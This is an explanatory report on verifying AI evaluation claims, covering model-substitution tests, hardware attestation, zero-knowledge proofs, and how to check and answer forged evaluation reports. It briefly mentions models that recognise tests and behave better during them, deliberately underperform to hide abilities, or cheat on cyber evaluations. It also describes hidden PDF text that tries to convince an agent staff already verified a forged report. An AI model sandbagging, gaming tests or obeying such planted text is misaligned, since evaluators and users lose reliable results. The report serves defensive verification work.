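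Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, check a model's identity by repeatedly asking it to choose a letter, number or color. Models differ in how often they choose each option. Suppose the genuine model chooses 7 in 40% of its answers and a cheaper one does so in 20%. In 50 answers, the genuine model should choose 7 about 20 times, give or take three or four, so ten would be suspicious. The researchers combined the evidence from five such questions and tried the test on 16 models, including closed ones. They detected most complete substitutions with 250 requests, at a cost of less than five cents.

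The auditor needs a trusted source of the genuine model for comparison, such as the developer's own API. Changes to the settings or hidden instructions can also make the genuine model fail, so a failed test is a reason to question the provider rather than proof of fraud.

A provider may substitute only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual replies that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor runs that model and calculates how surprising each token in a reply is. If *s* is a token's surprise (minus the log of its probability), *H* is the average surprise expected at that point and *σ*<sup>2</sup> is the variance, the reply's score is

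*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*<sup>2</sup>.

For example, if a reply's total surprise is 12 above the expected amount and the variances add up to 9, *z* is 12/3 = 4. Honest providers use different settings, which usually shift all the replies' scores together. The test therefore adjusts for temperature, a setting that controls randomness, so that the scores balance around zero. It then flags the provider if more replies still score above 3 than honest providers' settings would explain.

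With 200 replies, a tenth of them from a substitute model, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. In one combination, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its own developer, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 replies. The test requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude.

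A dishonest provider could defeat any of these tests by recognizing the auditor's questions and using the right model only for those. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary-looking prompts and new accounts.

An evaluator could still make silent updates easier to notice by asking the model Miao and colleagues' five questions on the day of the test and saving the answers. If a hospital reported odd behavior six months later, the evaluator could repeat the questions for a few cents and see whether the model seemed to have changed. It should keep the questions private, because a provider that knew them could store the old answers and return them.

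### How hardware can vouch for a test

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the machine's owner. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. It signs the statement with a secret key that the owner isn't supposed to be able to extract.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks that the recipient of an attestation should make. The signature has to trace back to the chip maker's certificate. The hash of the program has to match the one the recipient expects. The attestation also has to include a random number the recipient has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.

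Bicakci wants to use this for AI systems that help score grant applications. The attested record would cover the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the application itself. The record of an AI evaluation needs to cover just as much, because the same weights can behave quite differently with another system prompt. Bicakci cautions that showing the right program processed the right input doesn't make its decision a good one. But a firm that had only filled in a template, as Delve's critics allege, would have no such record.

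### Attestable Audits

The most complete design for AI evaluations comes from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*. It addresses a standoff between evaluators and developers. A developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and an evaluator doesn't want to reveal its questions. In this design each gives its secret only to a protected machine:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
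2. The machine starts from a published program and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs an attestation covering the program and the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model so that only this machine can read it, and the auditor encrypts the test in the same way.
4. The machine decrypts both, hashes them and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model or the test from interfering with anything else.
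5. The machine releases one overall score. The hardware signs an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
6. The machine publishes the score and attestation in a transparency log, then shuts down.

(The paper's pseudocode includes only the two hashes in the signed data and publishes the score separately. A real system would have to sign the score too, or somebody could attach a different number.)

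The hospital could then use the model on another protected machine. That machine fetches the earlier attestation from the log, hashes the model that the developer loads and stops if the hashes differ. With each reply, the hospital gets an attestation that ties together its prompt, the reply, the model and the model's test score. A signed PDF can't provide that link, but this method works only if the developer agrees to run its service this way.

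Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's servers and tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, which they quantized to four bits per weight to fit the available memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU, XSum (summarizing news articles) and ToxicChat (responding to toxic messages and attempts to bypass safeguards). They then repeated the tests without the protection.

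| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Summary similarity | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| Unprotected, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| Unprotected, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 0.49 | 1.7% |
| Unprotected GPU, model not quantized | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 0.58 | 2.6% |

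The protection itself doesn't seem to affect the MMLU score. With 500 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could easily explain the differences among the first three rows. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the GPU's lead, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to more precise weights and different limits on text length.

The paper's design allows a developer to test a quantized model and serve the full one. The hardware can attest that it made the quantized model from the full one, and the paper treats the quantized model's score as a valid approximation. But the attestation shows only where the quantized model came from. Here the two models' MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points, and a safety test might show a larger gap or none.

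Schnabl and colleagues say their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but that figure matches the unprotected four-core set-up in their table. The protected one costs $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the GPU, or about 48 times as much.

Speed is a bigger problem for the tests that institutes now run. Kimi K3 was allowed 100 million tokens for each simulated attack on a company network. The protected prototype would take about 21 months to generate that many, and the GPU would take less than six days. The simulated network would also have to run on protected machines, because an attestation of the model alone wouldn't show what it had attacked.

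Protected GPUs should be much faster. Cai and colleagues ran a similar small model on an NVIDIA H100 with its protection switched on. With 64 requests at once, it produced 943 tokens per second, compared with 971 without protection, a loss of less than 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was about 15%. These results are encouraging, but the model fitted on one chip. The largest models need several GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that H100 protection didn't extend across more than one.

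*Laminator* (2024) applies the same idea to model cards. A protected machine measures a property of a model and signs the result together with a record of what it measured. The developer bundles these attestations with the chip maker's certificates, and a reader's program turns the bundle into a card containing only the claims it could verify. Protected hardware can also train models, so a card could cover how the developer trained the model. An attacker could copy the card, as the makers of the fake OpenAI model copied a real one, but a program that compared the card with the fake model's files would find that they didn't match.

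### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it or relying on trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights much as a hash would. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights gave a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without learning anything about the weights.

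Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Language models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each grid has 4,096 rows and columns. Computing *A* × *B* directly takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes only about 50 million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Real proof systems use more elaborate checks that also cover the model's other steps and keep the grids hidden.

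*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to whole evaluations. Its method combines proofs of a model's answers to a set of questions into one attestation that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score. The questions are public, so the method suits open benchmarks but not CAISI's private tests, for which Attestable Audits would be a better fit.

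The main obstacle has been the time it takes to make a proof, but that time has fallen quickly. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a system for language models that took about 22 seconds to make a proof for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on a larger model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) introduced a much faster system and described Anthropic's FlashProve.

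| System | Model | Parameters | Reported proving speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Not stated | About 22 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

These speeds come from different hardware and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable, but they do show that opinions about feasibility go out of date fast. In April 2026, Bicakci called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Seven months later, Sable could prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model for 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving 500 answers of that length would take about 13 hours on one GPU and cost $32.

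Sable's proofs reveal some information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them entirely, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. Each 4,096-token proof is about 135 megabytes and takes an ordinary processor core 19 seconds to check.

FlashProve keeps the weights hidden, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes. By default, each proof confirms only the most likely token after a 1,024-token passage. That would be enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is one letter. At the reported speed, 500 questions would take less than 80 minutes. FlashProve also has an option for longer replies that covers every token but applies a looser standard. According to Solberg, this option would also accept a reply that the provider had cut short.

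Both systems produce proofs for a slightly different model from the one people normally use. Ordinary AI software rounds numbers differently on different machines, so the same calculation can give slightly different results. Proof systems need exact results, so they convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's converted version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. An evaluator should therefore test the converted model, and the provider should serve it too.

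Long tasks remain difficult to prove. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's computation one layer at a time, identifies attention as the bottleneck. Attention relates each token to the earlier ones, so the computation it requires grows faster than the length of the text. The longest passage in Solberg's tests was 16,384 tokens, far fewer than an AI agent processes in a day of work.

Proofs can require less computation if people accept a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a system that spot-checks paths through the network. A reader can check one of its proofs in 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but an error outside the checked paths could presumably go undetected.

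### Attacks on trusted hardware

Recent attacks suggest that Schnabl and colleagues are too optimistic when they argue that encrypted memory keeps out even an attacker with physical access to the machine. In BadRAM, presented in May 2025, a doctored memory module makes two addresses point to the same memory location, which lets the attacker bypass the processor's protection.

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, is a more serious threat to attested evaluations. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key could produce a valid attestation for a test that never ran. A developer that tested its own model on its own servers would have the physical access needed for this attack and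 a motive to carry it out.

Chip makers can fix some flaws with updates, and readers can then reject attestations from machines that haven't been updated. But the makers don't promise to stop every physical attack. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, NVIDIA's white paper on H100 protection puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" outside its scope. The practical defense is to run the test in a guarded data center that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls. Readers then have to trust the data center's owner, which is easier than trusting the developer.

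Readers also have to trust the chip maker, which could sign a false attestation or lose its keys. In the prototype, Amazon supplied both the servers and the attestations. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that a forger would have to defeat whichever hardware a given reader trusts. However, every machine receives the model and the questions, so a single insecure one could leak them. The approach is therefore a good defense for an open model on a public test, but it is risky if either is secret.

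Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both problems because they depend on correct software rather than special hardware. Solberg reports that FlashProve has computer-checked proofs that its protocol is sound, but that its developers have only tested the programs that implement it. A bug in those programs could let a false claim through.

### What an attested score leaves open

**Poor or leaked tests.** Attestation can confirm that a model scored 90%, but the score means little if the test has wrong answers or the model saw the questions in training. For example, an attested score on the original version of FrontierMath would have been an accurate record of a flawed test. Attestable Audits partly protects against leaks because the developer sees only the overall score, not the questions. But its design doesn't fix bad questions, and it would still sign an inflated score if a model cheated, as AISI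 found models doing in its cyber evaluations.

A developer with a genuine attestation for every run can still publish only the best score. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, publishing the best of 20 runs would overstate it by about 3.7 points on average. Attestable Audits requires the auditor to supply the encrypted test for each run, so the auditor can count the runs. The auditor could also enter each run in the public log before sending the questions, then require either a score or an explanation for every entry. This wouldn't stop a developer from practicing on a public test beforehand.

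Comparing hashes would catch a company that submits a specially prepared model for testing and sells another. But a model can also recognize a test and behave more safely during it, or deliberately underperform to hide an ability. Hashes can't reveal this because the model's weights are the same during the test and in normal use. Schnabl and colleagues mention deliberate underperformance as a problem for audits, but their protocol can't detect it, and neither can a zero-knowledge proof. Evaluators have to address it in other ways, such as making tests resemble real use and studying the model's internals.

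### Whether anyone publishes evaluations this way

No evaluator or AI company appears to have published a test of a frontier model with a hardware attestation or a zero-knowledge proof of the result. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at the evaluation tools that Amazon, OpenAI and Google offered to customers and found that none signed its results. It concluded that attestable evaluation results still needed research and development before companies could offer them. That finding covers commercial tools and is weak evidence of what the companies do internally.

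Before the whole system is in place, evaluators could print the root hash of any model they download, which takes almost no effort. For a closed model, the developer could publish a hash of the weights when it gives an evaluator access. The evaluator couldn't check the hash through an API, but a regulator or court that later obtained the weights could check whether they matched it.

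## Checking a report before relying on it

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused an unnamed food delivery company of exploiting its drivers. The company supposedly gave each driver a "desperation score" and withheld well-paid orders from those who seemed to need money most. The post received 86,000 upvotes. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, asked the poster for evidence and received an 18-page technical paper about the scoring system, apparently written at Uber. The paper was fake and probably written by AI.

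### Why the fake paper was convincing

The paper had an impressive title, "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling", a date in October 2024, the name of an Uber research group and a "Confidential" watermark on every page. Newton admits that it fooled him at first. Like many genuine AI papers, it was full of charts, diagrams and formulas, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that they were nonsense. For most of his career, few people would have spent the time needed to make such a document just to trick a reporter. He also wanted a scoop, and the accusations fitted what he already believed about delivery companies. Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets also treated the allegations as credible.

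The paper was suspicious because it supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including some that had nothing to do with the score, such as a scheme for evading regulators. Near the end, it included a proposal to listen through drivers' phones for crying or arguments. Newton showed it to a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who said that companies describe their experiments in narrow documents and don't put plans to exploit people in writing. A hospital buyer who has never read a CAISI report could get similar help from someone who has.

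The poster's behavior was another clue. His messages had kinds of spelling mistakes that the original post didn't. He told Newton that other reporters had the paper and asked when Newton would publish, but couldn't suggest a colleague who might explain the paper. When Newton asked for his name and a LinkedIn profile, he said goodbye and later deleted his account.

### What AI detectors added

The poster had also sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge. Google's image models add an invisible watermark called SynthID, which its Gemini chatbot can detect. Newton gave Gemini the photo, and according to its response, Google AI had generated or edited most or all of it. This was strong evidence but not quite conclusive, because the poster had said he would blur his name, and an honest source might use a Google tool for that. If Gemini had found no watermark, Newton would have learned little,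 since the poster could have used another company's software.

The Verge ran the 586-word Reddit post through several AI detectors and chatbots, with mixed results, according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram, Gemini and Claude classed the post as probably AI-generated, while ChatGPT was undecided. ZeroGPT and QuillBot classed it as human-written, so someone who checked only with QuillBot would have been reassured.

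The AI-text detector Pangram is popular among journalists, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). But even a perfect detector would be a poor test for forged evaluations, because honest evaluators also use AI to write. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are forgeries, and AI helped write 90% of the forgeries and 30% of the genuine reports. The detector would flag 18 forgeries and 294 genuine reports, so only about 6% of the flagged reports would be forgeries. It would also miss a forgery made by changing one number in a human-written report.

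A professional look isn't good evidence that a report is genuine either. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reports that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers. Small mistakes aren't strong evidence that a report is fake. Simula's genuine article about Anthropic's system card calls AISI by its old name, the AI Safety Institute.

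### Five checks, in order

Someone who receives a finding can check it as follows:

1. Find the report on the issuer's own site, starting from the home page.
2. Check the signature, or compare the file's hash with the published one.
3. Match the model's name, version and settings, and the date of the test, with the product on offer.
4. Ask the issuer, through a contact found independently.
5. Check that the numbers agree with each other.

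A reader who finds an identical copy on the issuer's site can usually skip the fourth step. That step matters most when the report is missing from the site or the sender calls it confidential or leaked.

### Finding the original

The reader should ignore any link that came with the report. For the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, the reader can start with Anthropic's launch announcement, which refers to section 6.2.3.1 of the card for results on misaligned behavior. If a copy lacked that section or had different results there, the difference would need an explanation. Other people's archives can also help. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* gives the address of Anthropic's page for the card and sends readers there for a fresh copy.

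The original may have several versions. Anthropic's servers hold at least two PDFs of this card, at different addresses but both dated June 9 on the cover. On June 25, Anthropic changed the summary's description of the risk from misaligned behavior from "low" to "very low". According to the changelog, the summary had contradicted section 2.4, where the rating was already "very low". A buyer who compared the two copies without reading the changelog might suspect tampering, because a dishonest seller would want the same change.

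If a developer's card describes an outside evaluator's work, the reader should find the evaluator's report too. Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and corrected it the next day. It revised its account of findings from Eleos AI Research, a group that studies AI welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. It also removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that came from another model, Claude Opus 4.6.

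### What a missing signature means

A valid signature is good evidence that a report came from its named issuer. How strongly a missing signature suggests forgery depends on how often the issuer signs its reports. Suppose 2% of the reports circulating under an institute's name are forgeries, and no forger has the institute's signing key. Then, of 1,000 reports, 20 are forged and unsigned, and 980 are genuine.

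| Genuine reports that are signed | Unsigned genuine reports | Unsigned forgeries | Chance that an unsigned report is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| 20% | 784 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 95% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 99% | About 10 | 20 | 67% |

In general, if *f* is the share of reports that are forged and *s* is the share of genuine reports that are signed, the chance is

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)).

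If an institute signs only a fifth of its reports, readers have almost no reason to distrust an unsigned one, because most of its genuine reports are unsigned too. METR, AISI and CAISI don't appear to sign any of theirs, so for now a missing signature on a report in their name is no evidence of forgery.

Even if 95% of genuine reports are signed, an unsigned report is more likely to be genuine than forged, so the buyer should ask about it before accusing anyone. But this assumes that 2% of reports are forged, which may be too low for unsolicited reports from a reseller who hopes to make a sale. If 10% of such reports were forged, the chance that an unsigned one is forged would rise from 29% to 69%.

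Signatures can also get lost if they are separate files and a reseller innocently forwards only the PDF. Suppose the institute signs 95% of its reports but half of the signed copies lose their signatures in transit. Then only 47.5% of genuine copies arrive signed, and the chance that an unsigned copy is forged falls to 3.7%. The buyer should therefore look for the signature on the institute's site before concluding anything from its absence.

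### Matching the model, version and date

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic ran some of the tests for its system card on one and some on the other. Where Fable 5's safeguards are triggered, it scores about the same as an older model, Opus 4.8. A drug company that bought Fable 5 because of Mythos 5's biology scores could get much worse results than it expected.

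Outside tests of Fable 5 also need checking, because some of the answers may have come from Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Opus 4.8 took over tasks in Claude Code when they triggered a safeguard. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so an evaluator who read only the answers could miss it. Through the API, the same tasks produced a refusal unless the evaluator had set up a fallback to Opus.

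Suppose a test has 100 tasks and 20 of them trigger a safeguard, so Fable 5 refuses them. Fable 5 solves 72 of the other 80, and Opus would solve 10 of the 20 refused tasks. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures will report 72%. One who uses Opus's answers for the refused tasks will report 82%, and one who leaves those tasks out will report 90%. All three could honestly call the result Fable 5's score, so a buyer needs to know which method the evaluator used.

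The date matters because a provider can change a model's behavior without renaming the model. By June 11, two days after the card came out, Anthropic had changed how Fable handled requests about developing advanced AI, so test results from June 10 might not apply a week later.

Sometimes it is impossible to tell which model produced a result. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) withdrew a ranking of five models, partly because there was no record of exactly which models the providers had served. It also withdrew a comparison of two set-ups of Claude, which turned out to have used the same prompt. A signature on the original ranking would not have helped with either problem.

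### Asking the issuer

The reader shouldn't take the issuer's phone number or email address from the report or from a chatbot. The issuer's website, reached by typing its address by hand, is a safer source. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), a summary the OECD marks as AI-generated, reports that scammers have planted fake customer service numbers in answers from Google's and OpenAI's systems, and that people who called them lost money.

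The buyer could send the institute the file's title, date, hash and main result, then ask whether the institute issued that exact file, whether the file is still current, and which version of the model it covers. These narrow questions are easier to answer than "Is this real?"

An organization's denial is strong evidence when a claim rests entirely on that organization's name, as with the fake Bellingcat video. A denial is weaker evidence when the document accuses the company that supposedly wrote it. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied the Reddit accusations, but a guilty company might have denied them too, so Newton also needed the engineer's opinion and the test of the badge. If nobody replies, a journalist can wait or report that the document is unconfirmed, and a buyer can leave it out of the decision.

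### Checking the numbers

Simple arithmetic can expose some forgeries. If an evaluator planted 50 attacks, an assistant can't have resisted 62.4% of them, because 31 out of 50 is 62% and 32 out of 50 is 64%. The figure would be possible with 500 attacks, since 312 out of 500 is 62.4%. A reader can also check that a table's rows add up to its totals and that the summary agrees with the detailed results.

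Two correct figures can appear to conflict if they are different kinds of average. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) recalculated results on 3,399 questions from BFCL, a test of how well models use software tools. The questions fall into ten groups of different sizes.

| Model | Every question counts equally | Every group counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.1% | 76.9% |
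| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.7% | 77.6% |

Claude scores higher on one average and GPT on the other. The paper treats this result as exploratory because the full test has 3,981 questions and the test's makers don't define an overall score that weights the groups equally. The result is still a good reason to ask how someone calculated an odd figure before calling it a forgery. Anthropic's summary was inconsistent with section 2.4 for 16 days, although nobody had tampered with it.

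### How much of a system card an outsider can check

Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It didn't test the models. It found that several of the strongest results depend on Anthropic's internal test systems, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer.

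| Result in the card | Who can check it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on a public test | Anyone who can pay for the runs | Refusals, answers from Opus 4.8, unavailable settings |
| Mythos 5 on a public test | Trusted partners | No public access to the model |
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | AISI can confirm them | Outsiders can't rerun them |
| Anthropic's internal tests | Anthropic | Private methods and test systems |

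Simula found similar limits in the other companies' cards. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (when a model has seen test material during training). But it had stopped giving some details about contamination that it used to include.

Critics' claims need checking too. Simula objected that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that weakened the model on advanced tasks without telling users. This seems to be the first version of the safeguard on AI development, which Anthropic replaced on June 11 with one that switches to an Opus model. If so, the objection was fair when the card came out but soon went out of date.

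A hospital choosing an email assistant would care most about attacks that hide instructions in messages. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to its recent models on such attacks in the card's summary, and reports the best result yet on a test by the security company Gray Swan. Simula concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking them. They could both be right, because the card covers several tests, including separate ones for coding and web browsing. The hospital should look for the test closest to the assistant's job instead of relying on either summary.

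In August 2026 the centre advised against treating system cards as independent safety assurance and recommended that organizations run their own tests for high-risk uses. Simula's *State of AI in Norway* describes a free testing tool called SimpleAudit. One AI model plays a user who keeps pushing over several turns, and a second model scores the answers. If the model being tested is downloadable, a hospital can run the whole test on its own computers. Under sustained pressure, even the strongest downloadable model that Simula tested gave a critically bad answer about one time in five. The scoring model can make mistakes, so staff should read some of the answers themselves. These tests can't show that a published score is genuine, but they may be more useful to the hospital in deciding whether to buy the model.

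### Chatbots that repeat forgeries

Many people will ask a chatbot about a report instead of opening it, but chatbots can repeat false claims they find online. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed this by publishing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He based the ranking on an invented contest in South Dakota and put himself first. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact, he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

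Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data showed almost no search interest in the subject, which made it easy to dominate. A little-known AI model could be just as easy a target. A fake evaluation of an obscure medical model might be the only one a chatbot could find, whereas a fake evaluation of Claude would compete with thousands of genuine pages.

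A Business Insider reporter tried to take Germain's title with a similar page and failed. Germain thinks his claim was harder to displace because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, though the BBC article made clear that it was false. Companies also use the technique to promote themselves. In a study Germain cites, ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and about 44% of the time it cited a company's list that ranked the company's own product first.

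Forged news can spread in the same way. The forged magazine story that NewsGuard said it found in Google's AI summaries was an April 2026 article in the style of France's Le Point. It claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had deserted after medical treatment in France. The Ukrainian outlet Gwara Media debunked the claim (Ormanzhi, in *Debunking Russian fakes. No, over 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers didn’t desert*). According to Wannenmacher, Google's summary relied on a report that cited Le Point, not on the magazine itself. A reader who checked Le Point's own site would have found no such article.

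Euronews (2026) reported on a July study of chatbots' answers about stories from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. In 52% of the answers, the chatbot rejected or debunked the false claim in some way. In another 30.9%, it discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, so the user had no reason to be suspicious.

Asking an AI system about a picture is no safer. When Full Fact searched for frames from a fake video of damaged Russian warplanes, Google's AI gave several descriptions, none of which identified the footage as fake (*Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*). Someone who uploads a forged benchmark chart might likewise get a fluent explanation of it, with no warning that it is fake.

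### What an AI agent should check

An AI agent can act on a forged finding before any person reads it. Suppose a hospital lets an agent manage its software, and the agent receives a PDF in which CAISI supposedly warns of a dangerous flaw in the hospital's email model and recommends a replacement. Before doing anything, the agent should:

1. Fetch the report from an address on a list that the hospital's staff have approved, and ignore any links in the message.
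2. Check the signature, if the issuer uses them, with a public key that staff have already stored.
3. Compare the hashes of the model files in the report with those of the files that the hospital runs.
4. Look for a newer version or a withdrawal.
5. Trace any supporting articles to their sources. Ten websites that repeat one PDF count as one source.

An AI agent can do most of these checks in seconds and, unlike most people, can run them on every report. But a forger can try to mislead the agent with hidden text in the PDF saying that staff have already verified the report. The agent should treat everything in the document as information to check, never as an instruction. It also shouldn't be able to change the approved addresses or keys, because a forger who fooled it could then add their own.

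If some checks fail or can't be completed, the safest response depends on what the agent is considering doing. Pausing the email model for an hour causes little disruption if the warning is false and may prevent harm if it is true. Installing the recommended replacement is riskier, because a forger may have written the warning to get that model into the hospital. The agent should leave that decision to a person, who should contact CAISI first.

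## Responding when a forgery circulates

Suppose someone posts a forged PDF on X in the name of the Larkfield Institute, the fictional evaluator, warning that a popular email assistant leaks patient records and telling hospitals to switch it off. Most people who see the PDF won't check it, so Larkfield has to decide whom to tell and how publicly.

### What the impersonated evaluator should do

Larkfield should:

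1. Confirm internally that the document isn't its own.
2. Save the evidence.
3. Post a denial at an address people already know.
4. Warn those most likely to act on the fake.
5. Ask platforms and web hosts to remove it.
6. Publish an account of what happened.

Confirming that the document is fake can take longer than expected. Staff should look for its hash in Larkfield's list and signing log, then ask whoever worked on that assistant, because the PDF might be a leaked draft or a real report with one number changed. If Larkfield called a leaked draft a forgery and its author later came forward, people would have good reason to doubt Larkfield's next denial. While staff are checking, Larkfield can say that it hasn't published the document, which is true of a leaked draft as well as a fake. If the fake appeared on Larkfield's own account, someone has also broken into that account, and Larkfield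 has to issue the denial from somewhere the intruder doesn't control, as the SEC's chair did when he used his own account.

Larkfield should save the evidence before asking for the forgery to be removed, because a successful request also removes the evidence. It should keep the file, the address and time of each post, and any emails with their full headers. It can also publish the forged file's hash so that other people's software can recognize exact copies.

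The denial should identify the fake by title, explain what is false and link to any real report on the same product. The German public broadcaster BR24 handled one fake this way, according to The New Arab's *Pro-Kremlin propaganda targets TNA sister publication Misbar, other MENA fact-checkers* (2024). When an account in the Matryoshka network posted an invented BR24 video, BR24 replied with a link to an article on its own site, where it denied making the video and connected it to pro-Russian accounts. People who had seen the fake could see the reply and follow the link to a site the forger didn't control.

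Larkfield should phone the assistant's developer, any hospitals it knows are using the assistant, and the other evaluators that journalists are likely to call, because a web page won't reach a hospital technician who is about to switch it off.

Requests for removal sometimes work. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, wrote to the companies that had registered web addresses for sites posing as the FTC. The companies took down 13 sites, including "ftc-gov.us" and "federaltradecommission.org", according to FTC (2025). A small nonprofit's letter would probably be less effective. NewsGuard waited at least four days for X and Bluesky to decide on its reports. Even the US patent and copyright offices told the FTC that they have no law enforcement power against people who impersonate them, according to the Federal Register (2024).

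The later account should cover when the fake appeared, what it claimed, when Larkfield responded, and what Larkfield will change. METR's disclosure of its own security mistakes is a good model. Larkfield should name a culprit only if it has evidence, because a wrong accusation would itself be a false finding.

### When to answer publicly

Janina Lückoff, who heads BR24's fact-checking team, told The New Arab that the team considers what a claim might be meant to achieve before checking it. The team focuses on claims that reach many people and could unsettle them.

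That is a sensible test for a broadcaster, but an evaluator also has to consider who has seen the fake. A forged report could lead to a bad purchase even if it reaches only one hospital's buyer, while a video with 10,000 indifferent viewers might have no effect. The evaluator can warn the buyer privately.

The forger may also want a public answer, as those who flood fact-checkers with fakes seem to. The Matryoshka operators asked Misbar, a fact-checking site that covers the Middle East, about a supposed Banksy mural in Paris that showed a baby Volodymyr Zelensky on Joseph Goebbels's lap. Misbar published a full debunk two weeks later. Its English editor said the requests hadn't affected its work, but the debunk may have introduced the picture to some readers.

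An evaluator can also post a denial without promoting it. Anyone who searches for the fake will find the denial, but the evaluator's other followers won't hear about it.

| Situation | Private warning | Denial on the evaluator's site | Promotion of the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer receives a forged report | Yes | Short entry | No |
| Obscure accounts tag journalists | To those who ask | Short entry | No |
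| A fake spreads widely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fake moves a share price or makes hospitals switch off software | Yes, by phone | Immediately | Immediately, through every channel |

### Does debunking spread a fake?

Suppose 2,000 people have seen a fake and 400 believe it. Larkfield's denial reaches 100,000 people who hadn't heard of the fake, and one in 200 later misremembers the claim as true. The denial has then created 500 new believers, more than the 400 it could have corrected. If 60,000 people had believed the fake and the denial had persuaded a quarter of them, it would have corrected 15,000 people, far more than the 500 it misled.

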